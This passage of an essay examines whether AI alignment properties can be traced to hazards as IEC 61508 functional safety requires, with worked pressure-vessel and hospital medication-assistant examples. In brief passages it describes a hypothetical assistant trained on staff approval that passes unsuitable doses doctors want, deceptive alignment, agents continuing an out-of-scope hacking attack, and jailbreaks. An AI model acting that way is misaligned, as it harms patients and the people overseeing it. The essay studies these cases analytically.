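# Can AI alignment properties be traced to hazards as functional safety standards require?

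## What do functional safety standards require, and what would count as tracing a property to a hazard?

Functional safety engineering deals with systems that act when something dangerous starts to happen, such as a sensor and valve that release gas when the pressure in a tank climbs too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the field's central standard, IEC 61508, in 1998 and last revised it in 2010. Engineers who follow the standard must justify each safety requirement by the harm it prevents. AI alignment research tries to make AI models behave as people intend. Alignment researchers mostly aim for general dispositions, such as honesty, usually without starting from a particular accident. Whether anyone can justify such a disposition the way an engineer justifies a pressure valve depends first on what the standards mean by a hazard and a requirement.

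McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use "downstream" for the safety of a system where it is used and "upstream" for the safety of a general AI model apart from any one application. They regard traceability between the two as fundamental for assurance and for assigning responsibility. One of their examples is a humanoid robot, whose safety requirements depend on where it is used and can't be worked out from the robot alone. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers have to limit the force of its contact with them. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

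### The vocabulary of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 grew out of distrust of programmable controllers. Until the 1980s, simple electromechanical relays handled the logic in protective systems, according to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety engineers objected that software was harder to verify than wiring, that faults could stay hidden until a particular operating condition triggered them, and that easy changes to the code might introduce new faults. The standard set conditions under which industry could use these controllers. It has seven parts, and the first four are binding on anyone who claims compliance. Other industries have their own versions, including ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61511 for process plants. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early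 2027 as the expected date of a third edition.

Part 4 of the standard defines harm, hazard, hazardous event and risk. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems that India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reproduces the definitions. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and a hazardous event is an "event that may result in harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In Lundteigen's example of a washing machine, the rotating drum and the water are the hazards, the door opening while the machine runs is the hazardous event, and the consequences range from a wet floor to crushed fingers.

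The equipment under control (EUC) is the machine, apparatus or plant that needs protection, whatever its use. A safety function is intended to bring the EUC to a safe state, or keep it there, "in respect of a specific hazardous event". The Bureau of Indian Standards text doesn't define "safe state", but it defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe state is one in which the risk is tolerable. For the washing machine, that would be a stopped drum. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on safety functions, and the systems that carry them out, working correctly.

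Because a safety function must address a specific event, a change that only makes a machine better behaved in general is not a safety function in this sense. The definitions also assume equipment with a known use. General-purpose AI models do not fit that assumption well, because they can do many kinds of task and end up inside many systems their developers do not know in advance.

Functional safety covers only part of what keeps people safe. Good practice under IEC 61508 is to make the design less dangerous first, then add guards and protective devices, and then give users information. Safety functions belong to the second step. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning, illustrates the difference between a property and a safety function with a tank of flammable gas, an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Wall thickness is a property of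 the tank, and thicker walls make a burst less likely, but if the tank does burst, it may do so at a much higher pressure and cause more damage. A valve that performs the safety function of releasing gas as the pressure climbs helps to keep the tank out of the dangerous condition, even if the walls are thinner.

### From hazard analysis to evidence

The standard arranges the work in sixteen phases, from first concept to decommissioning. Engineers first draw a boundary around the equipment under control (EUC). They leave the safety systems outside it because they add those only once they know what needs protection. They then do a hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for the system's hazards, their causes and their consequences.

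A common method in process plants is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop in which specialists go through the plant section by section and combine guidewords with process parameters, as in "no" flow, "more" pressure or "less" level. In Lundteigen's worked example, the deviation is excessive pressure in a vessel that separates gas from liquid, the cause is an outlet control valve that closes when it should not, and the consequence is an explosion. The specialists then list the existing barriers and score frequency and severity. Fault tree analysis instead works back from a hazard to its causes, while failure modes and effects analysis works forward from a faulty part to its effects. None of these methods guarantees a complete list of hazards.

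The engineers then compare each risk with a threshold for tolerable risk. Authorities, companies or society at large set that threshold, which Lundteigen acknowledges is difficult because whoever sets it implicitly accepts that some people will be harmed. The offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety feature, such as the control room or the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years.

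When a risk exceeds the threshold, someone must write a safety requirement precise enough to check. The specification for a process plant must include more than twenty items, among them the safe state for each function, the events that will trigger the function and how often they will occur, the response time, and the reliability target. A software requirement might be that the program must carry out a high-pressure trip within 500 milliseconds.

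Engineers then gather evidence from reliability calculations, reviews, tests, and a final validation at the site. After the plant starts up, operators keep gathering evidence by logging failures. They use these logs to recalculate the reliability of each function, and they test more often or replace equipment if the result misses the target. In many industries engineers assemble this evidence into a safety case, which McDermid and colleagues describe as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in a defined operating environment. For a self-driving car, that environment is the operational design domain (ODD), which includes conditions such as road layout, speed limits and weather.

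### A pressure vessel, worked through

Suppose that the pressure in a vessel would exceed its design limit 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, if nothing intervened. The owner can tolerate 0.0002 such events a year, or one in 5,000 years. The proposed protection is an automatic relief function made up of a pressure sensor, a controller and a valve that vents gas to a flare. Each time the pressure climbs towards the limit, the vessel places a demand on this function. Call the probability that the function fails on a given demand PFD. The vessel then overpressures at a rate of 0.1 × PFD per year, and that rate must not exceed 0.0002:

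PFD ≤ 0.0002 / 0.1 = 0.002

The function may fail on at most one demand in 500. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one before.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand (less than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
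| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The relief function is called on once in ten years, so the probability of failure per demand applies, and 0.002 falls in the SIL 2 band. The requirement has to state the number as well as the level, because a function that fails on 0.005 of demands is also SIL 2 but would let the vessel overpressure 0.0005 times a year, more than twice what the owner can tolerate.

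The tolerable rate in this example is given, but engineers can derive it from the harm. An exercise in O'Reilly's *Answers to Examples*, the answer key to a functional safety handbook, starts from a maximum of one death in 100,000 years. One process failure in ten leads to a death, so the tolerable rate of failures that get past the protection is one in 10,000 years. The process fails 0.05 times a year. Dividing the tolerable rate of 0.0001 a year by 0.05 again gives 0.002, which corresponds to SIL 2.

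A SIL also depends on whatever else protects the vessel. If the owner adds a purely mechanical relief valve that fails on one demand in ten, independently of the automatic function, the automatic function needs to reach only 0.02, which is SIL 1, even though its own sensor, controller and valve have not changed. The mechanical valve gets no SIL, because the functional safety standards do not address the design of purely mechanical equipment, but it is still included in the calculation. This is why the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), assigns no SIL to any particular function and leaves the level to an analysis of the application.

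The numerical targets suit random failures, such as a part wearing out, better than systematic ones. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake, and only a change to the design, manufacture or procedures removes it. Software errors are systematic. IEC concedes that nobody can, in general, assign a probability to systematic failures, so it lets developers claim the target once they have met all the standard's requirements, some of which tighten as the level rises. For example, automated checks for error-prone features of a programming language become highly recommended only at SIL 3 and SIL 4. A SIL is therefore partly a measured reliability and partly a prescribed amount of care. This matters a lot for AI models, because their failures come from training rather than worn parts. Even for ordinary equipment, showing a very low failure probability takes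 a lot of testing.

### Tracing in both directions

Traceability means keeping records that link these steps. *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024), a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides on the standard, describes tracing in two directions. In forward tracing, engineers check that later stages of the work adequately address each requirement, from the system's safety requirements to those for the software, and then to the design, the tests and the validation plan. In backward tracing, they check that each implementation decision has a requirement that justifies it. They also trace the safety requirements back to the "perceived safety needs" behind them.

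Applied to hazards, the rule is that every hazard with an intolerable risk has a requirement that controls it, and every safety requirement has a hazard that explains it. Leaving such a hazard without a requirement exposes people to a known danger. According to the slides, a requirement that traces to no hazard is a sign of something unnecessary, which adds complexity without necessarily meeting a need. Two-way tracing likewise helps ensure that developers build only what the requirements call for, according to NASA's software handbook.

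Machine learning mostly makes tracing harder in the forward direction. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of detecting all pedestrians on a road, and notes that it is hard to define every case in advance, such as a person in a wheelchair. It reports no such difficulty with the backward step, from safety requirements to safety needs, and calls that technique applicable to AI.

The first difficulty with alignment properties is tracing them backward to hazards. Someone who writes "the model shall be honest" has started with a requirement and must then find the hazard it addresses. Finding one is probably easy, since false statements can hurt people in many ways. But a safety function addresses a specific hazardous event, and each event has its own frequency and severity, and therefore its own target. A property that slightly lowers the risk of many different events needs a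 trace to each event it is supposed to control, or an argument that one target is suitable for all of them.

### The five links of a trace

From here on, a complete trace means a documented chain of five links, all of which the vessel has. The list condenses what the standards require engineers to do across the whole sequence of work, but no single clause of IEC 61508 sets it out in this form.

| Link | In the pressure vessel |
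|---|---|
| A named harm | An explosion kills or injures people nearby |
| A causal path to it | The outlet valve closes by mistake, pressure passes the design limit, the vessel ruptures |
| A checkable requirement | When the pressure reaches a set value, the relief function opens the vent within a stated time |
| An integrity target | At most 0.002 failures per demand, in the SIL 2 band |
| Evidence | Failure data for the parts, software reviews, tests before start-up, failure logs afterwards |

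The hazard analysis supplies the harm and the causal path, the safety specification supplies the requirement and its target, and verification and operation supply the evidence. Any of these links can fail on its own. "Loss of trust" is not a harm under IEC 61508, though some AI rules count such wider losses. "A misaligned model causes a disaster" gives a cause and an outcome but no path between them. A tester cannot check a requirement that a model "behave well", and a benchmark pass rate is not an integrity target until someone has connected it to a tolerable rate of harm. If a link is missing, an engineer cannot yet use the property to justify a claim that a particular risk is low enough, though the property may still be useful.

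### Three properties and a hospital system

Alignment researchers want many things from a model. Three of them are prominent and different enough from one another to make a fair test.

An honest model asserts only what its own information supports and does not try to mislead people through false statements or omissions. A model that repeats an error from its training data is inaccurate but not dishonest.

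A corrigible model accepts correction from the people responsible for it. It does not resist, evade or undermine their attempts to stop, change or overrule it, even when its task would go better without the interruption.

A model is robust to distribution shift if it still performs acceptably when the inputs it receives in use differ systematically from those in its training and testing. Robustness research often studies the narrower problem of whether a small change to one input, such as a slight rotation or poor light, changes the model's output. *Safety* illustrates this problem with a stop sign.

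Testing such properties against hazards requires a system that can hurt somebody. An invented example is a hospital medication assistant, which a software company has built on a general-purpose model trained by another company. When a doctor proposes a prescription, the assistant reads the patient's record, including weight, allergies, kidney function, current medicines and recent laboratory results. It checks the dose against the record, writes a short explanation of the check, and queues the order. A nurse or pharmacist must release the order before anyone gives the medicine. Staff can edit or cancel any queued order, and they can switch the assistant off and go back to checking doses by hand.

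The vocabulary of IEC 61508 fits this system fairly well. The EUC is the hospital's process for ordering and giving medicines, and the harm is injury to a patient. An order with a wrong dose is a hazard, like the wrong dosage rate in McDermid and colleagues' syringe pump example. The hazardous event is the release of that order. The safe state is an order on hold until a pharmacist has checked it, but the hold is safe only for a while because a late dose of insulin or an antibiotic can also injure a patient. In a real hospital, the rules for medical devices would come first, and IEC 61508 does not cover medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 series. Its order of work, from hazard to evidence, is still usable as a method.

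An ordinary trace for the assistant could begin with a patient who bleeds to death after an overdose of a blood thinner. On the causal path, the assistant misplaces a decimal point and passes a dose ten times too large, and a hurried nurse releases the order. The requirement is for a separate, conventional program to hold any order above a fixed maximum for that drug until a pharmacist signs for it. The target can be worked out as the vessel's owner did, from how often such orders would reach the program and how many overdoses the hospital can tolerate. For evidence, the hospital can test the program on past orders with planted errors and log its failures in use. None of the five links depends on whether the model is honest, corrigible or robust.

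## Is alignment a safety property at all?

The hospital's trace needs no alignment property, which raises the question of whether alignment belongs in a safety argument at all. Heidy Khlaaf argues that it does not in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), which she wrote for the security firm Trail of Bits and which was reissued as a preprint in June 2026. She argues that AI developers have conflated two things that engineers keep separate: what a system should do and the harm that may follow when it does it.

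### The turning lane

Khlaaf argues that value alignment is one type of system requirement. Value alignment means designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values. A system requirement is a statement of the functions that will satisfy somebody's intent or needs, and she treats intent and needs as human values. Safety means keeping a system from harming people, property or the environment, so safety engineers look for harm that a system could do while meeting its specification, as well as harm from failing to meet it.

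In her example, the system requirement is that an automated car moves into the correct lane for a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car does not cross a lane boundary if that would force any other road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Suppose the car is doing 10 metres per second and pulls in ahead of another car doing 15. To avoid a collision, the driver behind has to lose 5 metres per second before the gap closes, which takes a deceleration of at least 5² / (2 × gap). That is 1.25 metres per second squared for a gap of 10 metres, which is within the limit, and 2.5 for a gap of 5 metres, which is over it. The automated car ends up in the correct lane in both cases, so a tester who checked only the system requirement would pass both.

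The braking limit traces back to a hazard, a crash, while the lane requirement traces back to a passenger's wish to turn. Khlaaf thinks that developers who equate safety with meeting intent have in effect excused themselves from looking for hazards. In her view, a risk assessment is still necessary even when developers specify values to prevent harm, because complex systems can meet well-intentioned specifications and still cause harm.

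This argument seems right about method but less convincing about categories. The driver behind is also a stakeholder and surely needs not to be cut off, so the braking limit could also count as a system requirement under Khlaaf's own definition. It is a safety requirement because somebody derived it from a collision. A statement about honesty or corrigibility could become a safety requirement in the same way, if somebody derived it from a hazard.

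Many alignment researchers also use "alignment" more broadly than the definition Khlaaf attacks. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a literature review, counts 32 papers that define alignment as safety constraints, such as refusing harmful requests even when users try to trick the model. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes preventing harm as the core question of the current paradigm, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment researchers must produce evidence that hazardous behaviours are absent, following the model of safety-critical engineering. But a broader definition doesn't by itself trace alignment properties to hazards. According to the review, researchers often inherit their safety standards from existing datasets without checking whether they suit the population or the setting. If nobody derived a list of things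 to refuse from a hazard, the list is still only a requirement in Khlaaf's sense.

### Accidents from unintended behaviour

The older case for treating alignment as safety comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set much of the field's early technical agenda. The paper describes an accident as a situation where a designer had an objective in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. In one example, a robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room with a vase in the way. The reward covers only the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over if that is quicker. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room contains many other things to break, and listing them all may not be feasible.

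A hazard analyst would try to list at least the side effects that can hurt somebody. Amodei and colleagues instead look for a general way to limit side effects, because these are similar across tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. But the property is hard to state in a form that anyone could check. A penalty for every change from the room's initial state would lead the robot to resist changes that people make. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this problem, but doing nothing can be harmful, for instance when the robot is carrying something heavy.

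The vase and the turning lane are the same kind of case. The robot and the car each do what the specification asks but endanger something it left out. Much of the dispute is over the word "intent". Khlaaf treats intent and specification as much the same thing, so she would say the system causes harm while meeting its intent. Amodei and colleagues would say the system departed from its designer's intent, because the designer never wanted a broken vase.

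The two sides differ in substance over harm that the designer wants or is willing to accept. Nancy Leveson, the source of the gas tank example, describes a chemical plant in a column for Communications of the ACM that reliably produces its chemicals while polluting the land around it. If the owner knows about the pollution, it is not unexpected and so not an accident by the 2016 definition, but IEC 61508 counts environmental damage as harm. Raji and Dobbe (2024) raise this objection in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* and want a wider range of stakeholders, rather than a small group of developers, to work out safety requirements.

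Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would put both kinds of harm inside the field. They hold that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think the rival view, that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, is too narrow. They accept that some alignment research looks like engineering. Work on distribution shift, for example, resembles estimating the reliability of a component. But other projects do not, such as theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to harm humans as a means to their goals. They argue that if the field gave priority only to engineering methods, it would neglect such work and leave people less safe, particularly from autonomous AI agents, for which they see no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

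This is a good answer to the question of what researchers should study, but it doesn't settle whether a model's honesty, for example, can support a safety case. Harding and Kirk-Giannini classify projects by their aims. By their definition, someone who studies honesty in order to prevent injuries is doing AI safety research, even if they never identify an injury that more honesty would have prevented.

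### Reliable components in unsafe systems

The chemical plant illustrates a broader distinction in Leveson's column between reliability and safety. A reliable component meets its requirements, but whether that is safe depends on everything around it. A gun can be equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but firing it away from oneself is safe only in the desert. Leveson's real example is the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial reference software, which was safe in that launcher but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in Ariane 5.

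Leveson concludes that the hazards worth analysing belong to the whole system. Analysts can usually trace them to the behaviour of components, but they can't infer that the system is safe by showing that each component is safe in isolation. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method Leveson describes in the *STPA Handbook*, accounts for accidents in which components interact badly even though none has failed.

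A model's disposition to do what its developers intend looks a lot like reliability, and other companies will build the model into their own systems, so Leveson's warning about reused software applies. Her experience also supports Khlaaf's emphasis on looking beyond the specification. In hundreds of software-related accidents over forty years, she never saw one caused by a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements; the fault lay in the requirements. That record may be a poor guide to trained models. A conventional programmer writes the behaviour that the requirements call for, but Khlaaf notes that the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns. A trained model could therefore depart from good requirements much more often.

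Two fatal crashes show how investigators divide the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk, after its software failed to identify her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. The operator had been looking at a phone, and managers who could check on operators rarely did. In Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and the NTSB named the driver's overreliance on automation among the key causes. Raji and Dobbe point out that the companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads and should have expected such failures, so the investigators concentrated on the missing safety measures. Still, the perception failures contributed to the crashes, since a car that had recognised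 the pedestrian in time would probably not have killed her.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a similar argument about language models. A phishing email tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment, but its text is that of an ordinary email. The model never sees the malicious web page or attachment, so to reliably refuse to write phishing emails, it would have to refuse to write all emails. They recommend putting the defences in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses instead.

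Their argument is mainly about misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents, and they allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures do belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket rules don't help anyone decide which. A recent incident supports that reply. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an investigation by METR, a research organisation, into a hacking case involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI agents involved recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope of their task but continued. Since they had enough context to see what was wrong, part of the remedy could reasonably lie in the model.

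### Hazard, event, cause or failed safeguard

If a model has a bad disposition, a hazard analyst still has to decide whether to record it as a hazard or as a cause of one. IEC 61508 defines a hazard broadly enough to include a disposition. STPA defines it more narrowly, as a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, and the Eclipse Foundation's guide to STPA excludes failures of individual elements. Under that definition, the disposition of a model inside a larger system is at most a cause of a hazard.

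Khlaaf's own hazard table is closer to the wide definition. In one entry, the hazard is a training dataset that does not properly represent some groups of people, the trigger is the use of a skin cancer classifier on non-white skin, and the effect is a greater risk of missing a cancer. So her table can include a defect in how a model learned, as long as the analyst also supplies a trigger and an effect. To help analysts find such entries, she proposes defining the conditions in which an AI system should work.

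A disposition is not a hazardous event, because it doesn't happen at a particular time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) nevertheless lists deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while keeping a different goal, as a hazardous event. ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, has a looser category, the source of risk. Kovalevsky's *Understanding ISO 31000* (2023) gives the standard's definition as any element likely to give rise to a risk, alone or in combination with others. This definition easily covers dispositions, but it is broad enough to cover almost anything. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) treats alignment techniques as layers of defence that may or may not fail together. On that view, a misaligned disposition is evidence that a risk reduction measure has failed.

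The choice matters in practice. Suppose the software company trained the hospital's medication assistant by rewarding it whenever staff released an order unchanged. The assistant has learned to pass the doses that doctors want, so it passes a standard dose for a patient whose kidneys clear the drug too slowly. The dose is below the fixed maximum for that drug, so the separate program does not hold the order. A nurse releases it, and the drug builds up to a toxic level in the patient.

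| If the disposition counts as | What the hospital has to trace |
|---|---|
| A hazard | Every injury that passing unsuitable doses could cause, drug by drug, with a target for each |
| A hazardous event | Nothing yet, because the analyst must first replace it with something countable, such as the release of this overdose |
| A cause | The path from the overdose back to all its causes, including the disposition, a missing laboratory result and the doctor's mistake |
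| A failed risk reduction measure | The share of unsuitable doses that the assistant may pass, with evidence that it passes no more |

Some invented numbers show who carries the burden. Doctors order an unsuitable dose of this kind 100 times a year, the nurse misses one in ten of those that arrive, and the hospital can tolerate one release in ten years. If the hospital relies on the assistant as a risk reduction measure, the share p that the assistant may pass is given by

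100 × p × 0.1 ≤ 0.1, so p ≤ 0.01

The assistant has to stop 99 out of 100 doses of the kind it learned to pass, so its disposition is the hospital's central problem. If the hospital treats the disposition only as a cause of the hazard, it can give the assistant no credit for reducing risk and add a check of kidney function to the separate program. The program then has to meet the target of letting through no more than one in 100 of these doses, and nobody needs to prove anything about the assistant's values.

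The disposition still has some effect on the calculation, though. A nurse who reads the assistant's note that the dose is fine may look less carefully, much as the Tesla driver relied too heavily on Autopilot. If the nurse then misses half of the unsuitable doses, the limit for the program falls to 0.1 / (100 × 0.5) = 0.002, or one in 500. The right category therefore depends on the job the system's designers give the model, so an analyst can't determine it by examining the model alone.

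### Harm without misalignment, and misalignment without harm

Großmann warns against inferring misalignment from bad outcomes, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident or through effects outside the model, and a misaligned one may cause none. Predictive policing shows how a system can go wrong while doing what its users asked. The software sends more officers to an area, the officers record more crime there, and the software uses those records to send even more officers. This can happen even if the officers record crime accurately wherever they go.

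Misalignment without harm is just as easy to find. If the hospital used the same eager model to write its staff newsletter, the model would be no better aligned, but a flattering newsletter wouldn't injure anyone. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar point about jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's training. Critics said a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb were too naive to be a practical danger. Qi and colleagues expected the potential hazards to grow as models improved. They also noted that alignment training reduces accidental harm, even though attackers easily get past it.

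Neither kind of case shows that alignment is irrelevant to risk. Relief valves matter to safety even though a vessel with a working valve can rupture from corrosion, and a stuck valve does no damage in a year when the pressure never climbs. The useful quantity is the difference that the disposition makes in a given setting. Suppose the eager assistant passes 20 of the 100 unsuitable doses, a better-trained one would pass only 1, no other program checks them, and the nurse misses half of what arrives. The hospital then releases 10 overdoses a year instead of 0.5, so the disposition accounts for 9.5 of them, compared with none in the newsletter setting.

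Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) did a similar calculation with real data in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. In a benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. They multiplied the share it did not refuse by how often such requests occur in a collection of real conversations. This gave about 1 unrefused self-harm request and 7 unrefused hateful or toxic requests per 100,000 queries, a much wider gap than the refusal rates suggest. A crisis helpline built on the same model would receive far more requests about self-harm, so unrefused self-harm requests could easily outnumber hateful or toxic ones there. The company that trained the model cannot do this calculation for the helpline unless it knows that the helpline exists and what its callers ask.

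## Which functional safety definitions fail for general-purpose models?

The definitions in IEC 61508 assume known equipment with a known use. A company that doesn't know a crisis helpline has been built on its model can't specify either. Some of the definitions apply once a deployer chooses a use, but others remain hard to apply even to the finished system.

ISO and IEC tried to adapt the standard to AI in ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted. The report contains guidance and no binding requirements, but Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts also treat such documents as a guide to how the profession sees its own practice. TR 5469 covers AI in connection with guards and protective devices, but gives no method for AI in the earlier step of making the design itself less dangerous. Training a model to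 be honest or corrigible arguably belongs to that earlier step.

### Equipment and its intended use

The equipment under control (EUC) does something, such as carrying passengers or making chemicals, whereas TR 5469 defines an AI model as a physical, mathematical or logical representation of something else. A representation doesn't injure anyone until somebody connects it to people or machinery. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces passages from the EU's AI Act that draw a similar distinction. Under the Act, a model becomes an AI system only when somebody adds components such as a user interface. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can do many distinct tasks and fit into a variety of downstream systems, so a model with one fixed EUC would hardly count as general-purpose.

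IEC 61508 also treats the EUC as separate from the system that controls it. The tank and its controller are easy to tell apart, but a general-purpose model can fill either role. The hospital's medication assistant is part of the ordering process that needs protection, and the hospital may also want to rely on the assistant to provide that protection.

A deployer can draw the system boundary, but the base model may fall outside it. In a worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a company called RobotCorp uses Google's Gemini 2.5 to write and submit software changes. RobotCorp assures the model as configured there, with its permissions and the software that runs it. The base model as supplied is part of the system's environment, along with the internet and the law, and the safety case relies on it without assuring it. This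 gives RobotCorp a definite EUC, but its safety case doesn't establish anything about the model's general dispositions.

The boundary also has to include people. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticises the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, for defining a system as models plus components such as interfaces and content filters. That definition leaves out working procedures and users, such as the nurse who caught nine out of ten unsuitable doses in the earlier hospital calculation.

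Intended use has the same problem. A risk assessment under IEC 61508 covers the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and both need limits. TR 5469 recommends bounding the operational domain as precisely as possible, either as a space of input data or as a profile of real-world usage. For a language model, the input space is all the text that fits in its context window. If an input has 1,000 word fragments, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible inputs, so this bound excludes almost nothing an analyst would want to exclude. A usage profile is more practical because a developer can count the requests it receives. But the profile describes current customers, and one new deployer, such as the helpline, can change it.

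### A specific event and a vague specification

A safety function must address a specific hazardous event. A developer can say that a model should not help anyone poison someone, but doesn't know what the model will be connected to, how often such requests will arrive, or what else could prevent an answer from leading to an injury.

According to TR 5469, AI development can start from vague specifications or goals, and a vague specification is likely to undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because what counts as a safety function depends on the specification. If the software company specifies only that the assistant should "handle orders safely", a tester can't tell from the specification whether the assistant's hold on a large dose of insulin is a safety function working correctly or a fault that delays treatment.

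In a trained model, the choice of training data and the formula that scores the model's errors during training replace a written specification, so there are no individual statements to trace a behaviour to. A tester may find that the assistant approves an unsuitable dose, but can't point to a requirement that the developers implemented wrongly.

Engineers also cannot easily isolate a safety function inside a model. In conventional software, they map each risk from the hazard analysis to one or more mitigations, which they usually design not to interfere with each other so that they can test each one separately. Adding training examples to control a risk has an uncertain effect on the model, and examples added later for another risk can disrupt that effect. Even a developer who knew the hazardous event would therefore have trouble showing which part of the model addressed it.

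Ladkin suggests a condition that could help, which is that an analyst must know which queries other software will send to a model and whether the model answers them accurately. This is necessary because the answers may be part of a causal chain that leads to a hazard. Ladkin's paper leaves large language models aside. The condition looks very hard to meet for a public chatbot, since users make up the queries as they go. It is easier to meet for the hospital assistant, because the software company writes its prompts and can restrict it to orders and patient records.

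### No agreed safe state

A pressure vessel can reach a safe state by venting its gas, and a washing machine by stopping its drum. The obvious candidates for a language model's safe state are refusing, stopping or handing over to a person, and each of these is safe in some uses and dangerous in others. Refusing to write a limerick is harmless, but refusing to talk to a suicidal caller on the crisis helpline could itself be the hazardous event.

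Whether an AI system can stop safely depends on the setting, even for much simpler AI. Ladkin describes a NASA project that followed a 1989 crash at Sioux City, where an airliner lost all its aerodynamic controls and the crew could steer only with engine thrust. NASA flew a similar aircraft, an MD-11, with a neural network that translated the pilots' ordinary commands into changes in thrust. In an airliner that had really lost its controls, switching the network off would leave the pilots in the same position as the Sioux City crew. No vehicle finished the first off-road race for driverless vehicles in 2004, but a vehicle in such a race can stop without hurting anyone if organisers keep people off the course.

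Handing over to a person can also go wrong. In an example from TR 5469, a driver who has not noticed black ice thinks an autonomous vehicle is being needlessly careful and takes control. A developer can give a model the ability to refuse, stop or hand over control, but only someone who knows the application can decide which of these keeps people safe, and for how long.

### Harm without rights

The IEC definition of harm omits discrimination and loss of rights. If a hiring model rejects applicants because of their race but doesn't injure anyone or damage anything, it causes no harm under this definition. A simple scoring program could discriminate in the same way, but a general-purpose model can do so in hiring, lending and policing at once.

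TR 5469 is slightly inconsistent in how it uses the word "risk". It gives two definitions, one based on the probability and severity of harm and a wider one based on the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. It adopts the narrower definition for the rest of the document, but later warns that systems with little transparency can pose risks to fairness and accountability, which that definition does not cover.

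Khlaaf widens the severity scale. The second most serious of her four categories includes incitement, manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination, but only where they "may result in mental or physical harm", so discrimination still counts mainly when it may cause injury. If an applicant is refused a job because of race but stays healthy, the case would have to fall under another phrase in the same category, which covers consequential errors that affect many individuals.

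Listing discrimination as a harm is easier than setting a tolerable rate for it. An offshore operator can state how often it accepts losing an escape route, but a regulator would find it much harder to publish an acceptable number of racist rejections per year, because each one wrongs a particular person. Khlaaf acknowledges that tolerable risk is hard to determine for AI, including for what she calls ethical failures. Dobbe notes that the AI Act relies largely on product safety standards for enforcement, and shares critics' doubts that such standards can protect human rights.

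### Systematic failures that come from training

A systematic failure is one that can be removed only by changing something like the design or manufacture. Read generously, this definition covers trained models, since retraining changes the manufacturing process and adding a separate program that holds large doses changes the design around the model. But the definition is difficult to apply. An engineer is supposed to find the cause, change it and confirm that the failure has gone. If design determines how a model learns but not what it learns, as Khlaaf argues, the engineer may be unable to find the cause or confirm the repair.

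The cause of a neural network's failure can be hard to find. Ladkin reports that a group led by the computer scientist Ross Anderson found publicly available neural networks whose decisions depended on the order in which they had received their training data. Two models with the same design and the same training examples could therefore fail on different inputs. An engineer looking for a design mistake behind one of those failures might find only that the order of the data had caused it.

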